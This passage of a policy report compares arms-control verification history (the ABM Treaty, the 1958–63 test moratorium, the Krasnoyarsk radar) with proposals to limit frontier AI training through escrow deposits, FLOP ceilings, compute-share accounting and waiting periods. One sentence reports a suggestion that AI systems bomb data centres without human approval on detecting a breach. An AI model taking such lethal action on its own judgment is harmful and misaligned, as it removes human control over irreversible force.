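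The rules need to say what happens to the deposit if the judges can't agree. A friendly judge could protect a cheat by delaying if the default is to return the money, and a hostile judge could take it from an honest party if the default is forfeit. The United Nations resolution that endorsed the 2015 Iran deal made punishment the default. Once a participant reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to stop them, so Iran's friends could not block them with a veto. When Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions had returned. A bank holding $50 billion in escrow could face a similar dispute, so it would need to know in advance whose notice it had to obey.

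Forethought suggests avoiding any hesitation by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a breach. Automatic enforcement is much less dangerous when the penalty is losing a cash deposit, because a court can return the money if a sensor was faulty.

### Companies, investors and competition law

American companies own most of the data centres that a limit would cover, so they or their government would have to provide the deposit. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A does not account for how little an American president can do alone. Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. A public deposit of $50 billion would need a vote in Congress, and a company that lost its own deposit could sue.

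A government deposit also punishes the wrong people if a company cheats, because taxpayers lose the money. The government would need a way to recover the money from the company, such as requiring each builder to post its own bond before receiving a permit or a delivery of chips.

Money in escrow costs a company the difference between the return its investors expect and what the deposit earns. If investors expect 9 per cent a year and the deposit earns 4 per cent in bonds (both invented figures), $50 billion in escrow costs $2.5 billion a year. A performance bond, in which an insurer or bank promises to pay if its customer breaks a contract, might be cheaper. Such bonds are common in the building trade. At a fee of 1 per cent, cover for $50 billion would cost $500 million a year. But few insurers could pay out that much, and any that could would probably ask the company for security, which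 would tie up its assets again. The company may not be able to offer its chips as security if lenders already have a claim on them.

Competition law may be a bigger obstacle than cost. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that US courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but treat agreements to limit output as illegal however good the reason. An agreement among AI companies to pause development risks being treated this way, and a promise to build fewer data centres looks at least as much like a limit on output.

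The features that would make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement. A joint escrow account with written forfeiture terms would be very strong evidence. Arguing that competition is dangerous may not help the companies, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument from an association of engineers. Companies that lost could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), argues that fear of such lawsuits may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

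Each company could instead sign its own contract with a common auditor and pay its deposit to that auditor. Felstead considers separate contracts easier to defend, but not safe, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The cleanest solution would be a law that requires developers to stop when they reach set thresholds, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. In June 2026, Felstead thought Congress was unlikely to pass one soon.

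A law would also fit what the laboratories say they want. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A compulsory deposit would also address one of the complaints in Homeland Security Newswire about the White House Accord, that nothing in it changes the companies' commercial incentives.

### Money from somewhere else

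Locking up some construction money doesn't stop a party from spending other money. A company that puts $50 billion in a reserve fund can borrow the same amount, or rent a data centre that somebody else builds. The lease may not yet appear on the company's balance sheet, as is the case with many of the largest spenders' current leases. A government can fund construction through a secret military budget or a state bank.

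An escrow agreement would therefore have to limit construction by counting the chips, turbines and buildings that each party owns or rents, rather than by counting money. Auditors would use each party's accounts mainly to look for payments that don't match its declared equipment. They would find this easier with American companies that publish their accounts than with a Chinese state programme or a classified American one. Hidden projects like these have a low chance of detection and would require the largest deposits under the formula.

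## Where have treaties drawn the line between research and building?

A research-stage limit would apply earlier than a limit on construction, which applies only once a party is already spending heavily. The main precedents are the 1972 treaty on missile defences and the efforts between 1958 and 1963 to stop nuclear tests. In both cases, negotiators had to find a point where research turned into something the other side could see.

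### The case for stopping early

A weapon that exists only in a laboratory is easy to give up, because no factory has orders for it yet and no general has built a plan around it.

The argument assumes that governments control their own research. Solly Zuckerman, chief scientific adviser to Britain's defence ministry in the early 1960s, disagreed, arguing that technicians thought up new weapons and the military merely passed on their ideas. Leitenberg rejected that view in *Studies on Military R&D and Weapons Development*, written for Sweden's foreign ministry in 1984. The study's concluding chapter, *A Brief Summary and Questions of Arms Control*, calls Zuckerman's account "fatuous" because political and military leaders hire the scientists, set the questions and fund the research.

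If Leitenberg is right, a government can stop a line of research by ending its funding. But governments seldom did this for arms control. The Pentagon and Congress cancelled many projects that were obsolete, cost too much or didn't work. The closest Leitenberg found to an exception was between 1973 and 1975, when a senator managed to remove funding for more accurate submarine missiles from the budget.

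A limit can also come too early, before anyone knows what they would be giving up. Leitenberg summarises a study by Makins, who found two periods, or "windows", in which a limit is most feasible. The first opens when development has shown what a weapon could do, and closes when one side is ready to produce it. Missile defence had persistent technical problems, so this window stayed open for years, but it was brief for missiles with multiple warheads. The second opens once both sides have mastered the technology but haven't finished deploying it. By then their armed forces usually want the weapon, so a cap on numbers is more realistic than a ban.

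Schaper (1991), in *Arms Control at the Stage of Research and Development*, found that states generally reached agreements after deploying a weapon, after developing it but before deploying it, or when neither side expected to build it soon. The treaty banning nuclear weapons on the seabed is an example of the last kind. An American study had already concluded in 1964 that missiles on the ocean floor were impractical. The earliest limits may therefore be easy to agree on mainly because they cover things nobody wants, but they can still keep a new field closed before anyone has an interest in it.

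### Why research is hard to limit

Outsiders can badly misjudge laboratory work because it happens indoors. For years the Pentagon believed that a laser at Sary Shagan, a Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, could probably attack satellites. The building used 5 megawatts of electricity and had a large device for aiming a beam. In July 1989 the Soviet Union let American visitors in. The main laser's power was 20 kilowatts, about a hundredth that of the largest American laser weapon. American intelligence had found the right building but couldn't tell from outside how weak the laser was.

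Secrecy made it hard even to discuss the subject. Leitenberg's study was background material for a United Nations report on military research that was never published. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet expert on the panel insisted on removing information about the Soviet Union that was already public, and the American expert refused.

Research is also hard to define. Leitenberg quotes an arms control specialist who thought general control of research was impossible, because it would sometimes have to deal with individual scientists' intentions and thoughts. The same microbiology can protect public health or help make a weapon, but a treaty needs rules that officials can write down and check.

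Schaper accepts that civilian uses complicate matters, but argues that outsiders can work out the main purpose of a research programme if it is large, centrally planned and dependent on government money. Schaper's example is inertial confinement fusion, in which scientists use lasers or particle beams to compress a pellet of hydrogen fuel until it releases energy as a tiny hydrogen bomb would. The research might lead to power stations, and it also helps weapons scientists. The two uses have different requirements:

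| | Power station | Many military experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy released, compared with the energy of the beam | At least 100 times | Equal or less |
| Shots | At least 5 a second | About 1 a day |

The United States concentrated on a type of glass laser that needs several hours to cool after each shot. Beams of heavy ions might one day fire fast enough for a power station, but the technology was still at an early stage. Schaper took the choice of laser as the best sign that the American programme was mainly military. The United States later built a giant glass laser, the National Ignition Facility, largely to help maintain its nuclear weapons without testing them, which supports this view.

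This method can't prove that a programme has no military use, and it wouldn't work for small projects, which Schaper leaves out. Schaper would prefer to open large research programmes to foreign scientists, and thinks limits are most promising when both sides are at the same stage, because neither then fears giving away a lead. Peczeli (2024) is more sceptical, and argues that arms control should let states compete while reducing the risk of unintended conflict, rather than try to limit the development of emerging technologies at all.

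### Article V of the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 26 May 1972, did limit development. It was meant to stop either side from defending its whole territory, since the other would then build more missiles to get through. The Department of State (1972) set out the terms in a report to President Nixon. Each side could have two defended areas, at least 1,300 kilometres apart, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles and 100 launchers in each. The United States had to give up a site in Montana where construction had begun. In 1974 the two countries cut the limit to one area each.

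A cap on sites would mean little if a party could develop a system and then spread it across the country in months. Article V therefore banned the development, testing and deployment of missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Mobile systems need little site preparation, so a country could deploy them quickly once its factories were making them, and weapons in space would cover the whole country from the start. The article also banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly. Each side could still develop fixed land-based systems and test them at agreed ranges, with up to 15 launchers.

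The article didn't mention research, so its effect depended on when research became development. In July 1972 Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, told the Senate that development, and therefore the ban, began when a prototype or rough working model left the laboratory for field testing. He said an important reason for drawing the line there was that satellites and other national technical means would have trouble detecting earlier stages. He also said the Soviet delegation understood "development" in the same way, but the two sides never wrote the definition into the treaty.

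American plans also shaped the line. The United States had a secret programme on fixed, land-based lasers, and Nixon instructed the negotiators to protect it. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* lists research and development on land-based lasers as an exception to the treaty's ban on futuristic defences. The negotiators could accept a strict rule for mobile systems partly because neither side was close to having a mobile laser.

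The Biological Weapons Convention of the same year also bans development, but a laboratory can develop a germ weapon without any test that a satellite could detect, and the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after 1972 and ignored the ban for years. By 1984, Leitenberg thought that genetic engineering might already be weakening the ban.

### The broad reading

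In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), included work on lasers and other weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the ABM Treaty allowed the development and testing of defences based on "new physical concepts" (Harbour 1989, *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*). Eight days later, after protests from Congress and NATO allies, Secretary of State George Shultz called this "broad" reading fully justified but said that SDI would keep to the narrow one.

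The two readings differed only on mobile systems that used new technology.

| | Fixed on land | At sea, in the air, in space or mobile on land |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory research | Allowed | Allowed |
| Field tests of interceptors and radars | Allowed at agreed ranges | Banned |
| Field tests of lasers and other new devices | Allowed at agreed ranges | Narrow reading: banned. Broad reading: allowed |
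| Deployment of interceptors and radars | Allowed within the numerical limits | Banned |
| Deployment of new devices | Banned unless both sides agree on limits | Narrow reading: banned. Broad reading: banned unless both sides agree on limits |

The dispute was over two passages. Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. A separate agreed statement required the parties to discuss limits if either created systems based on "other physical principles". *Weighing the Evidence* (1987), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the statement would be unnecessary if Article V already covered new technology. The statement restricted only deployment, whereas elsewhere in the treaty the drafters named development and testing when they meant to limit them.

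Harbour answers that the word "currently" would be pointless if the list of components were complete, and that the agreed statement itself refers to future devices as "ABM systems", the term used in Article V. Harbour's argument is the stronger one, and the history supports it. In 1972 the Department of State told Nixon that the treaty defined an ABM system by its function. A Soviet negotiator had agreed during the talks that the ban covered future components as well as present ones. One of the two senators who voted against the treaty did so because it would prevent the testing of lasers in space.

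But even the narrow reading left room for argument about how far a test could go. A sensor in space was allowed to observe objects in orbit, but not to track a missile for interception. Particle-beam devices had to stay at low power. The administration believed it could field-test a device that was only a "subcomponent" or an "adjunct" and couldn't replace a whole interceptor or radar. According to *Weighing the Evidence*, thirteen projects designed to stay within such limits were under way by early 1987. The paper objected that these experiments couldn't show whether a complete defence would work.

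Congress settled the matter through its control of spending. Early in 1987, after reports that the administration was leaning towards tests under the broad reading, Senator Sam Nunn warned Reagan of a constitutional confrontation. Nunn then studied the negotiating record and concluded that the administration's legal analysis was seriously wrong. Late that year Congress barred SDI tests that went beyond the narrow reading, and renewed the restriction in the following years.

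The Senate also wanted to protect its role in making treaties, since its consent would mean little if a president could later adopt a reading that contradicted what officials had told senators. When it approved the treaty on medium-range missiles in May 1988, it added a condition that future presidents must interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it at the time. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993.

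The Soviet Union protested, and for years it made agreement on long-range missiles depend on the narrow reading. But members of Congress were best placed to stop an American test, because they knew what the Pentagon planned before anything left the laboratory and could refuse to fund it. A country whose legislature lacked that power would not have had this check.

SDI grew large even under the narrow reading, costing about $20 billion up to 1990. Some supporters still feared a research-only limit. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, which includes draft findings by minority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, warned that SDI would become an endless, wasteful research programme and that this would eventually kill it. Funding began to fall in real terms in 1988, but relations with the Soviet Union were improving by then, which explains the cuts at least as well.

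### Radars that took years to build

The ABM Treaty's limits on radars avoided the problem of defining development. A missile defence in 1972 needed large radars to track incoming warheads and guide the interceptors. These radars took years to build, and satellites could watch the construction, so if one side started building many of them, the other would know long before they worked.

Both countries also needed large radars to warn of an attack, so the treaty couldn't ban them outright. It required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. There they could detect approaching missiles but were poorly placed to direct a defence of the interior. They were also easier for an enemy to destroy.

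A further rule limited the size of phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many targets at once. The negotiators measured a radar's "potential":

potential = average power emitted (watts) × antenna area (square metres)

Neither side could build new phased-array radars above 3 million watt-square metres, except for missile defence at the permitted sites and test ranges, early warning, tracking objects in space, or verification. A radar emitting an average of 30 kilowatts through an antenna of 100 square metres would be exactly at the limit. Satellite images can show the antenna's size and direction, but analysts have to estimate the power.

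In the summer of 1983 the United States announced that it had found a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Work had begun around 1980. The site was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border, and the radar faced north-east across Soviet territory, so it broke both rules for early-warning radars. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. It also made its own accusations, including about new American early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain.

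The dispute lasted six years. In 1987 the Soviet Union halted construction of the radar, which never went into service, and let members of the US Congress visit the site. In September 1989 it offered to dismantle the radar without conditions, and a month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

The United States took about three years to find the radar and another six to get an admission. That would have been far too slow if the Soviet Union could have finished a nationwide defence in that time. But one radar was far less than a nationwide defence, and construction was so slow that the dispute ended before even that radar worked. The rules on position and direction also left the Soviet Union with only one excuse, the exemption for space tracking. The United States had no way to force an admission, however. It came when Mikhail Gorbachev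 wanted an agreement on long-range missiles and the radar was blocking it.

American officials could also learn little about the motive from seeing the breach. They suspected that the Soviet Union was preparing a nationwide defence. Soviet officials later explained that they had needed to close a gap in their early-warning network and had chosen the site because building in the far north would have cost much more.

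### The nuclear test moratorium

Nuclear tests are a form of research that other countries can detect. Explosions in the atmosphere spread radioactive debris across borders, and large underground ones shake the ground thousands of kilometres away. The specialist Leitenberg quotes on the difficulty of controlling research considered tests the obvious exception.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. The pause was due to begin on 31 October, but the Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November before stopping. Schelling used this pause as an example of restraint without a treaty. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first.

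Weapons research continued during the pause. The American laboratory at Los Alamos secretly carried out several dozen experiments in which explosives compressed nuclear material but released almost no nuclear energy. They were far too small for another country to detect.

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it set off the first bomb two days later. More than 50 tests followed in little over two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. The United States fell months behind in atmospheric testing because the Soviet Union had prepared in secret, while the United States still had to organise ships, aircraft and a Pacific test site.

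### Three inspections or seven

The negotiators still hoped to ban all tests, but underground tests were hard to verify. Seismographs could record a small explosion but couldn't always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to send inspectors to a number of suspicious sites each year. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year, believing American negotiators had said this would be enough. The United States had been asking for eight to ten and came down to seven early in 1963, but neither side moved any further.

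To see how much the difference mattered, suppose seismographs record 70 events a year that might be tests (an invented figure). Suppose also that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test site when they visit one.

| Secret tests in a year | Chance that three inspections find one | Chance that seven inspections find one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 10 | 37 per cent | 68 per cent |

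Neither number would have been much use against a single secret test, but seven would have been a real deterrent to a series. Good seismic data would have improved the odds of catching a violation in both cases, because inspectors could have chosen the most suspicious events. A compromise on five would not have finished the treaty, because the two sides had yet to agree on how large an area inspectors could search and who would be on the teams.

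The treaty signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and needed no inspections. It allowed underground tests, as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border, because the parties couldn't agree how to check a ban on them.

Verification wasn't the only obstacle to a complete test ban. Leitenberg writes that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff recognised that a complete ban would freeze an American lead, but preferred to let both countries keep testing because they trusted their laboratories to stay ahead.

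### The price of staying ready

The Joint Chiefs set four conditions for supporting the 1963 treaty. The United States had to continue an "aggressive" programme of underground tests, keep its weapons laboratories modern and well staffed, remain ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect violations.

The United States stayed ready to resume atmospheric testing because the Soviet Union had returned to testing in 1961. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, it could no longer count on months of atmospheric tests before the United States followed. None of the three original signatories has tested in the atmosphere since. Readiness probably contributed to this, but so did public anger about fallout and the freedom to test underground, and the evidence can't separate their effects.

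It also meant that each treaty came with a larger research budget. In 1972 the Pentagon responded to the ABM Treaty and the accompanying limits on missiles with a list of eight new or accelerated programmes, including further work on missile defence. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs said they couldn't support the agreements without these programmes. Officials described them partly as a hedge in case the agreements collapsed. The Soviet Union decided to develop or deploy at least seven kinds of new weapon in the mid-1970s, when relations were supposedly at their best. Leitenberg concluded that if anything had substantially restrained military research, it was the specific restrictions written into treaties.

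The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Within days of the withdrawal, work began on interceptor silos at Fort Greely in Alaska. The United States had been developing and testing fixed, land-based interceptors for years, as the treaty had always allowed, but the first interceptor didn't go into its silo until July 2004. Russia therefore had more than two and a half years' warning from the date of the notice.

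## Could a limit at the research stage hold for frontier training?

The ABM Treaty's limits took effect when a prototype left the laboratory for field tests that satellites could watch. An AI experiment never leaves the data centre, and from outside it looks like any other work there. A research-stage limit on AI therefore needs to be based on something a monitor can measure, such as operations, chips or the age of the model doing the research.

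### What counts as research

| Activity | What the developer does | What a monitor could count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small experiments | Tries a new method on a small model | FLOP per run, if the developer logs every run |
| Test runs | Trains medium-sized models to predict how a large one will behave | FLOP per run, and the chips in use |
| Work on algorithms | Looks for ways to get the same capability from fewer operations | People, publications and code |
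| Post-training | Changes a finished model by training it further | FLOP per run, and which model it started from |
| AI doing research | Has models write code, run experiments and analyse results | Text the models produce, and jobs they start |

The last activity is the newest. Anthropic measured it for *When AI builds itself* and found that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025.

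Laboratories don't publish how they divide their compute between experiments and final runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented but plausible example of a company that spends 66 per cent of its compute on making models more capable, with experiments, data generation and final runs counted together.

In the running example, a rival with 2 million H100-equivalents needs 14.5 days of its whole stock, or 4 per cent of a year's compute, for a run of 10^27 FLOP, the largest that the agreement allows. If the rival spent 66 per cent of that year's compute on capabilities and made one such run, it would have 62 per cent left for experiments and other development work. A limit on only the largest run would therefore barely restrict its research.

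### FLOP ceilings

Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical thresholds in four of the eight proposals they compared. The four, all from 2025, are MIRI's draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, published in November), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

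| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on computing speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | | |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s), licence above 10^17 (100) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s), licence above 10^18 (1,000) |

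The highest compute ceiling in these bans is 1,000 times the lowest. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is below the two highest ceilings and 500 times the lowest. For comparison, EA Crux Project's *Compute (AI Capabilities)* lists reporting thresholds of 10^26 FLOP in the United States and 10^25 in the European Union.

The next table converts the lowest and highest bans into chips and time, using the same 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip as before.

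| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 5 years | about 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 289 days |
| 2 million | 21 minutes | 14.5 days |

A run of 10^27 FLOP occupies 100,000 chips for most of a year, and a site of that size is hard to hide. A run of 10^24 FLOP occupies 1,000 chips for a month, and satellite images don't reliably show sites that small. A ceiling low enough to restrict research is therefore too low to check from outside, so monitors would have to be in the data centres or have trustworthy logs.

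A lower ceiling also adds little breakout time. In the running example, the forbidden run of 10^28 FLOP takes 145 days on all 2 million chips, whether the legal maximum is 10^27 or 10^24. Under the lower limit, the cheater has less experience with large runs and may first want to do runs of 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, but those three together take only 16 days on all the chips. Understanding what went wrong in each might take much longer. That delay is the main benefit of limiting test runs, though it shrinks as AI systems take over the analysis.

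A FLOP ceiling doesn't stop a party from redirecting chips that serve customers to training. A limit on speed does more to prevent this, because it applies whatever the hardware is doing. A cluster limited to 10^20 FLOP/s needs 289 days for a 10^27 FLOP training run. But OpenAI's Abilene site is already ten times as fast, so its owner would have to divide it into at least ten clusters with slow links between them, and inspectors would have to check the cables.

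### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues start from the fear that superintelligence would kill everyone, and want a halt that could last decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its initial Executive Council, with a technical body under them. The main rules on training are:

- Nobody trains a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Nobody uses more than 10^23 to modify a model that already exists.
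- A developer that wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP first reports its code, data and expected total. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s goes into a declared and monitored site within 120 days.

The drafters chose the chip limit to fit the FLOP limits. They assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, which makes each chip about 2.5 times as fast as in the table above. At that speed, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would need an impractical two years to reach the ban at 10^24. The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is less secure, since the same chips reach it in 73 days. That matters because between 50 and 100 models had already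 used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download those whose developers released them.

The draft also requires developers to count either the total operations in the number format they used or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Otherwise a developer could train in 8-bit numbers and count each operation as half an operation.

Redirected chips are less of a problem here because inspectors would already be on site. If they noticed a forbidden run within two days and the other side still needed 60 days to respond, the response would come by day 62. The run would take 145 days, or 72 once the other 2 million chips are in service, so the response would come at least ten days before it ended. The draft also lets the technical body order chips to be shut off when it can't tell what they are doing.

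The declaration deadline and the inspection rules weaken this. A party that starts a forbidden run on the day the agreement takes effect would have done 83 per cent of it by day 120, when the last clusters have to be in declared sites. Monitors would therefore have to cover the largest sites first, and the drafters suggest such a schedule, with sites above 100,000 H100s declared in the first ten days. Surprise visits to suspicious sites also require consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each could still use its own intelligence services, and would probably treat the other's veto as an admission of a violation.

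The drafters concede that leaving the chips in place may make breakout time too short. If the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, breakout might take a cheater a decade or more. The drafters kept the chips because people benefit from running existing models. They rely instead on monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules.

### Better algorithms erode a fixed ceiling

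Past trends suggest that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, or 27-fold in three years. This rate is close to the halving every eight months assumed at the start.

The ceiling could be lowered by the same factor, but the chip limit would have to fall with it, from 16 H100s to five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they don't want anyone to monitor those.

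Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7, which is roughly two years of normal progress. A body that lowered the ceiling once a year could therefore be two years behind within a month of setting it.

According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cheaper training lets more developers reach a given level of capability and lets each developer reach a higher one. Large investors usually stay ahead because they combine better methods with more compute. Under a compute ceiling, they could no longer use the extra compute, so more and more followers would catch up. A leader would give up most of its advantage, and monitors would have more developers to watch.

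Rapid growth in inference could also undermine rules based on training thresholds, according to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*. MIRI's ceilings would not restrict inference, since the draft counts only work that changes a model's parameters.

### Banning the research itself

MIRI's draft therefore restricts some research as well as training. The restricted research includes better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A division of the technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish.

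A ban on research is hard to verify, but the draft makes some violations detectable by requiring any training run above 10^22 FLOP to use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors could find a new method in such a run by reading the code, and it would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. They would miss a method that its inventors kept for a secret run.

For the rest, the drafters would have inspectors interview former AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that might be doing forbidden research. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. This monitoring looks feasible for the few hundred, but much less so for the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences. The drafters also admit that a few researchers with common hardware could develop a different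 kind of AI unnoticed.

An imperfect ban could still be useful. If it slowed progress from threefold a year to 1.5-fold, a ceiling would weaken by a factor of 3.4 over three years instead of 27. Nobody knows whether a ban could slow progress that much, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question to future research.

In the running example, a research ban keeps the 145-day run from getting shorter, though it doesn't lengthen the run by itself. Without the ban, a cheater who waited a year could use threefold research progress to get the same model in 48 days. The other side's response on day 90 would then come about six weeks after the run had finished.

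### Capping the share of compute for capabilities

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed limiting what companies do with their compute rather than the size of any training run. A company would move chips from capabilities research to serving customers and other work, and publish accounts to prove it.

The company would log the hours of chip time each job used. For a research job, it would also record the owner, the type of chip, the code and the data, with links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customer work, it would record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether it will use the results in training. It would also keep the conversation, unless the customer's contract forbids this.

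Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. Chips that are switched off, broken or waiting as spares count as idle. In the example, the accounts look like this before any slowdown:

| Use | Share of compute |
| --- | --- |
| Capabilities research and development | 64 per cent |
| Serving customers, with results that feed back into training | 2 per cent |
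| Serving customers, other | 19 per cent |
| Other research and development | 4 per cent |
| Checking for misuse | 4 per cent |
| Idle | 7 per cent |

The first two lines make up the 66 per cent. With pacing, their combined share falls to 20 per cent and the share for customers rises to 51 per cent. The company would earn more from its chips in the short run, so investors should find this kind of limit easier to accept than a freeze on construction.

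The company might publish the accounts every two weeks, with an estimate of its own errors and short descriptions of, say, 30 projects it had classed as harmless. It would choose these at random, weighted by the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute classed as harmless were really capabilities work, and readers could always recognise it, they would find at least one case among the 30 projects 96 per cent of the time. If the share stayed at 2 per cent, they would find a case in a single report 45 per cent of the time, and within six reports, or about three months, 97 per cent of the time.

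An outside auditor would check the accounts. Dean and Larsen say the basic version isn't robust enough against a company that wants to cheat, but extra measures could bring the error down to about 6 per cent. The loopholes that worry them most include compute that a company uses elsewhere and capabilities work that it labels as something else, both of which can happen without anyone telling an outright lie.

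If the error is 6 per cent of all compute, a rival in the running example could misuse 120,000 of its 2 million chips. Those chips alone would take 6.6 years to complete the forbidden run, so an error of that size is tolerable.

Even without breaking the cap on shares, a cheater could complete a run of 10^28 FLOP in about two years by using a fifth of the stock, or 400,000 chips. It could finish sooner if it stayed within the cap for a year, completing half the run, and then broke the cap by switching all its chips to the run. The rest would take another 72 days. The other side would probably learn of the switch from the next accounts, two weeks or more later, and by the end of the 60 days to respond, the run would be complete. A cap on shares therefore needs a FLOP ceiling alongside it.

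A percentage cap also needs a limit on growth in total compute. Cutting the share from 66 to 20 per cent reduces capabilities compute by a factor of 3.3. If a company doubled its total stock every year, its capabilities compute would return to the original amount in 21 months while staying within the cap.

The accounts would be harder to trust between rival states. Dean and Larsen want American companies to publish theirs where false statements can be punished, first in the safety frameworks that California law requires and later in financial reports. A Chinese state laboratory has no investors who could sue it over a false report, so the United States would need its own way to check the logs.

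### Can anyone tell safety research from capabilities research?

Much research improves both safety and capability. A better method for getting models to follow instructions, for example, makes them safer and more useful, so a company under a cap would be tempted to label such work as safety research. Dean and Larsen's rule counts all mixed work as capabilities research, which removes the temptation but also penalises a lot of safety research.

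AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests a way to avoid most of the sorting. Companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. A company that used the safety share for capabilities work would have to publish the results, so it would be paying for research that its competitors could use. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

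This is a neat solution inside one country, but publication has drawbacks. Companies might keep their best models and code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The proposal would begin with a 5 per cent minimum and allow some redactions. Any published capabilities results would also help developers everywhere, including those outside the agreement, and would weaken a FLOP ceiling faster.

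A company could get around the rule on customers by "selling" compute to a friendly firm that used it to produce training data and sent the data back. AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on records of customers' use. An auditor can check for this in contracts and data logs, but the rule still depends on a judgement about purpose, and a state that owned both firms could hide the connection between them.

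### Waiting periods

The speed limit in Amodei's November essay is a waiting period for AI systems that do research. A new model much more capable than earlier ones could not help develop the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has begun a 14-day trial on its own models. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the wait is meant to work like a control rod in a reactor, keeping the cycle of AI building AI from speeding up unsupervised.

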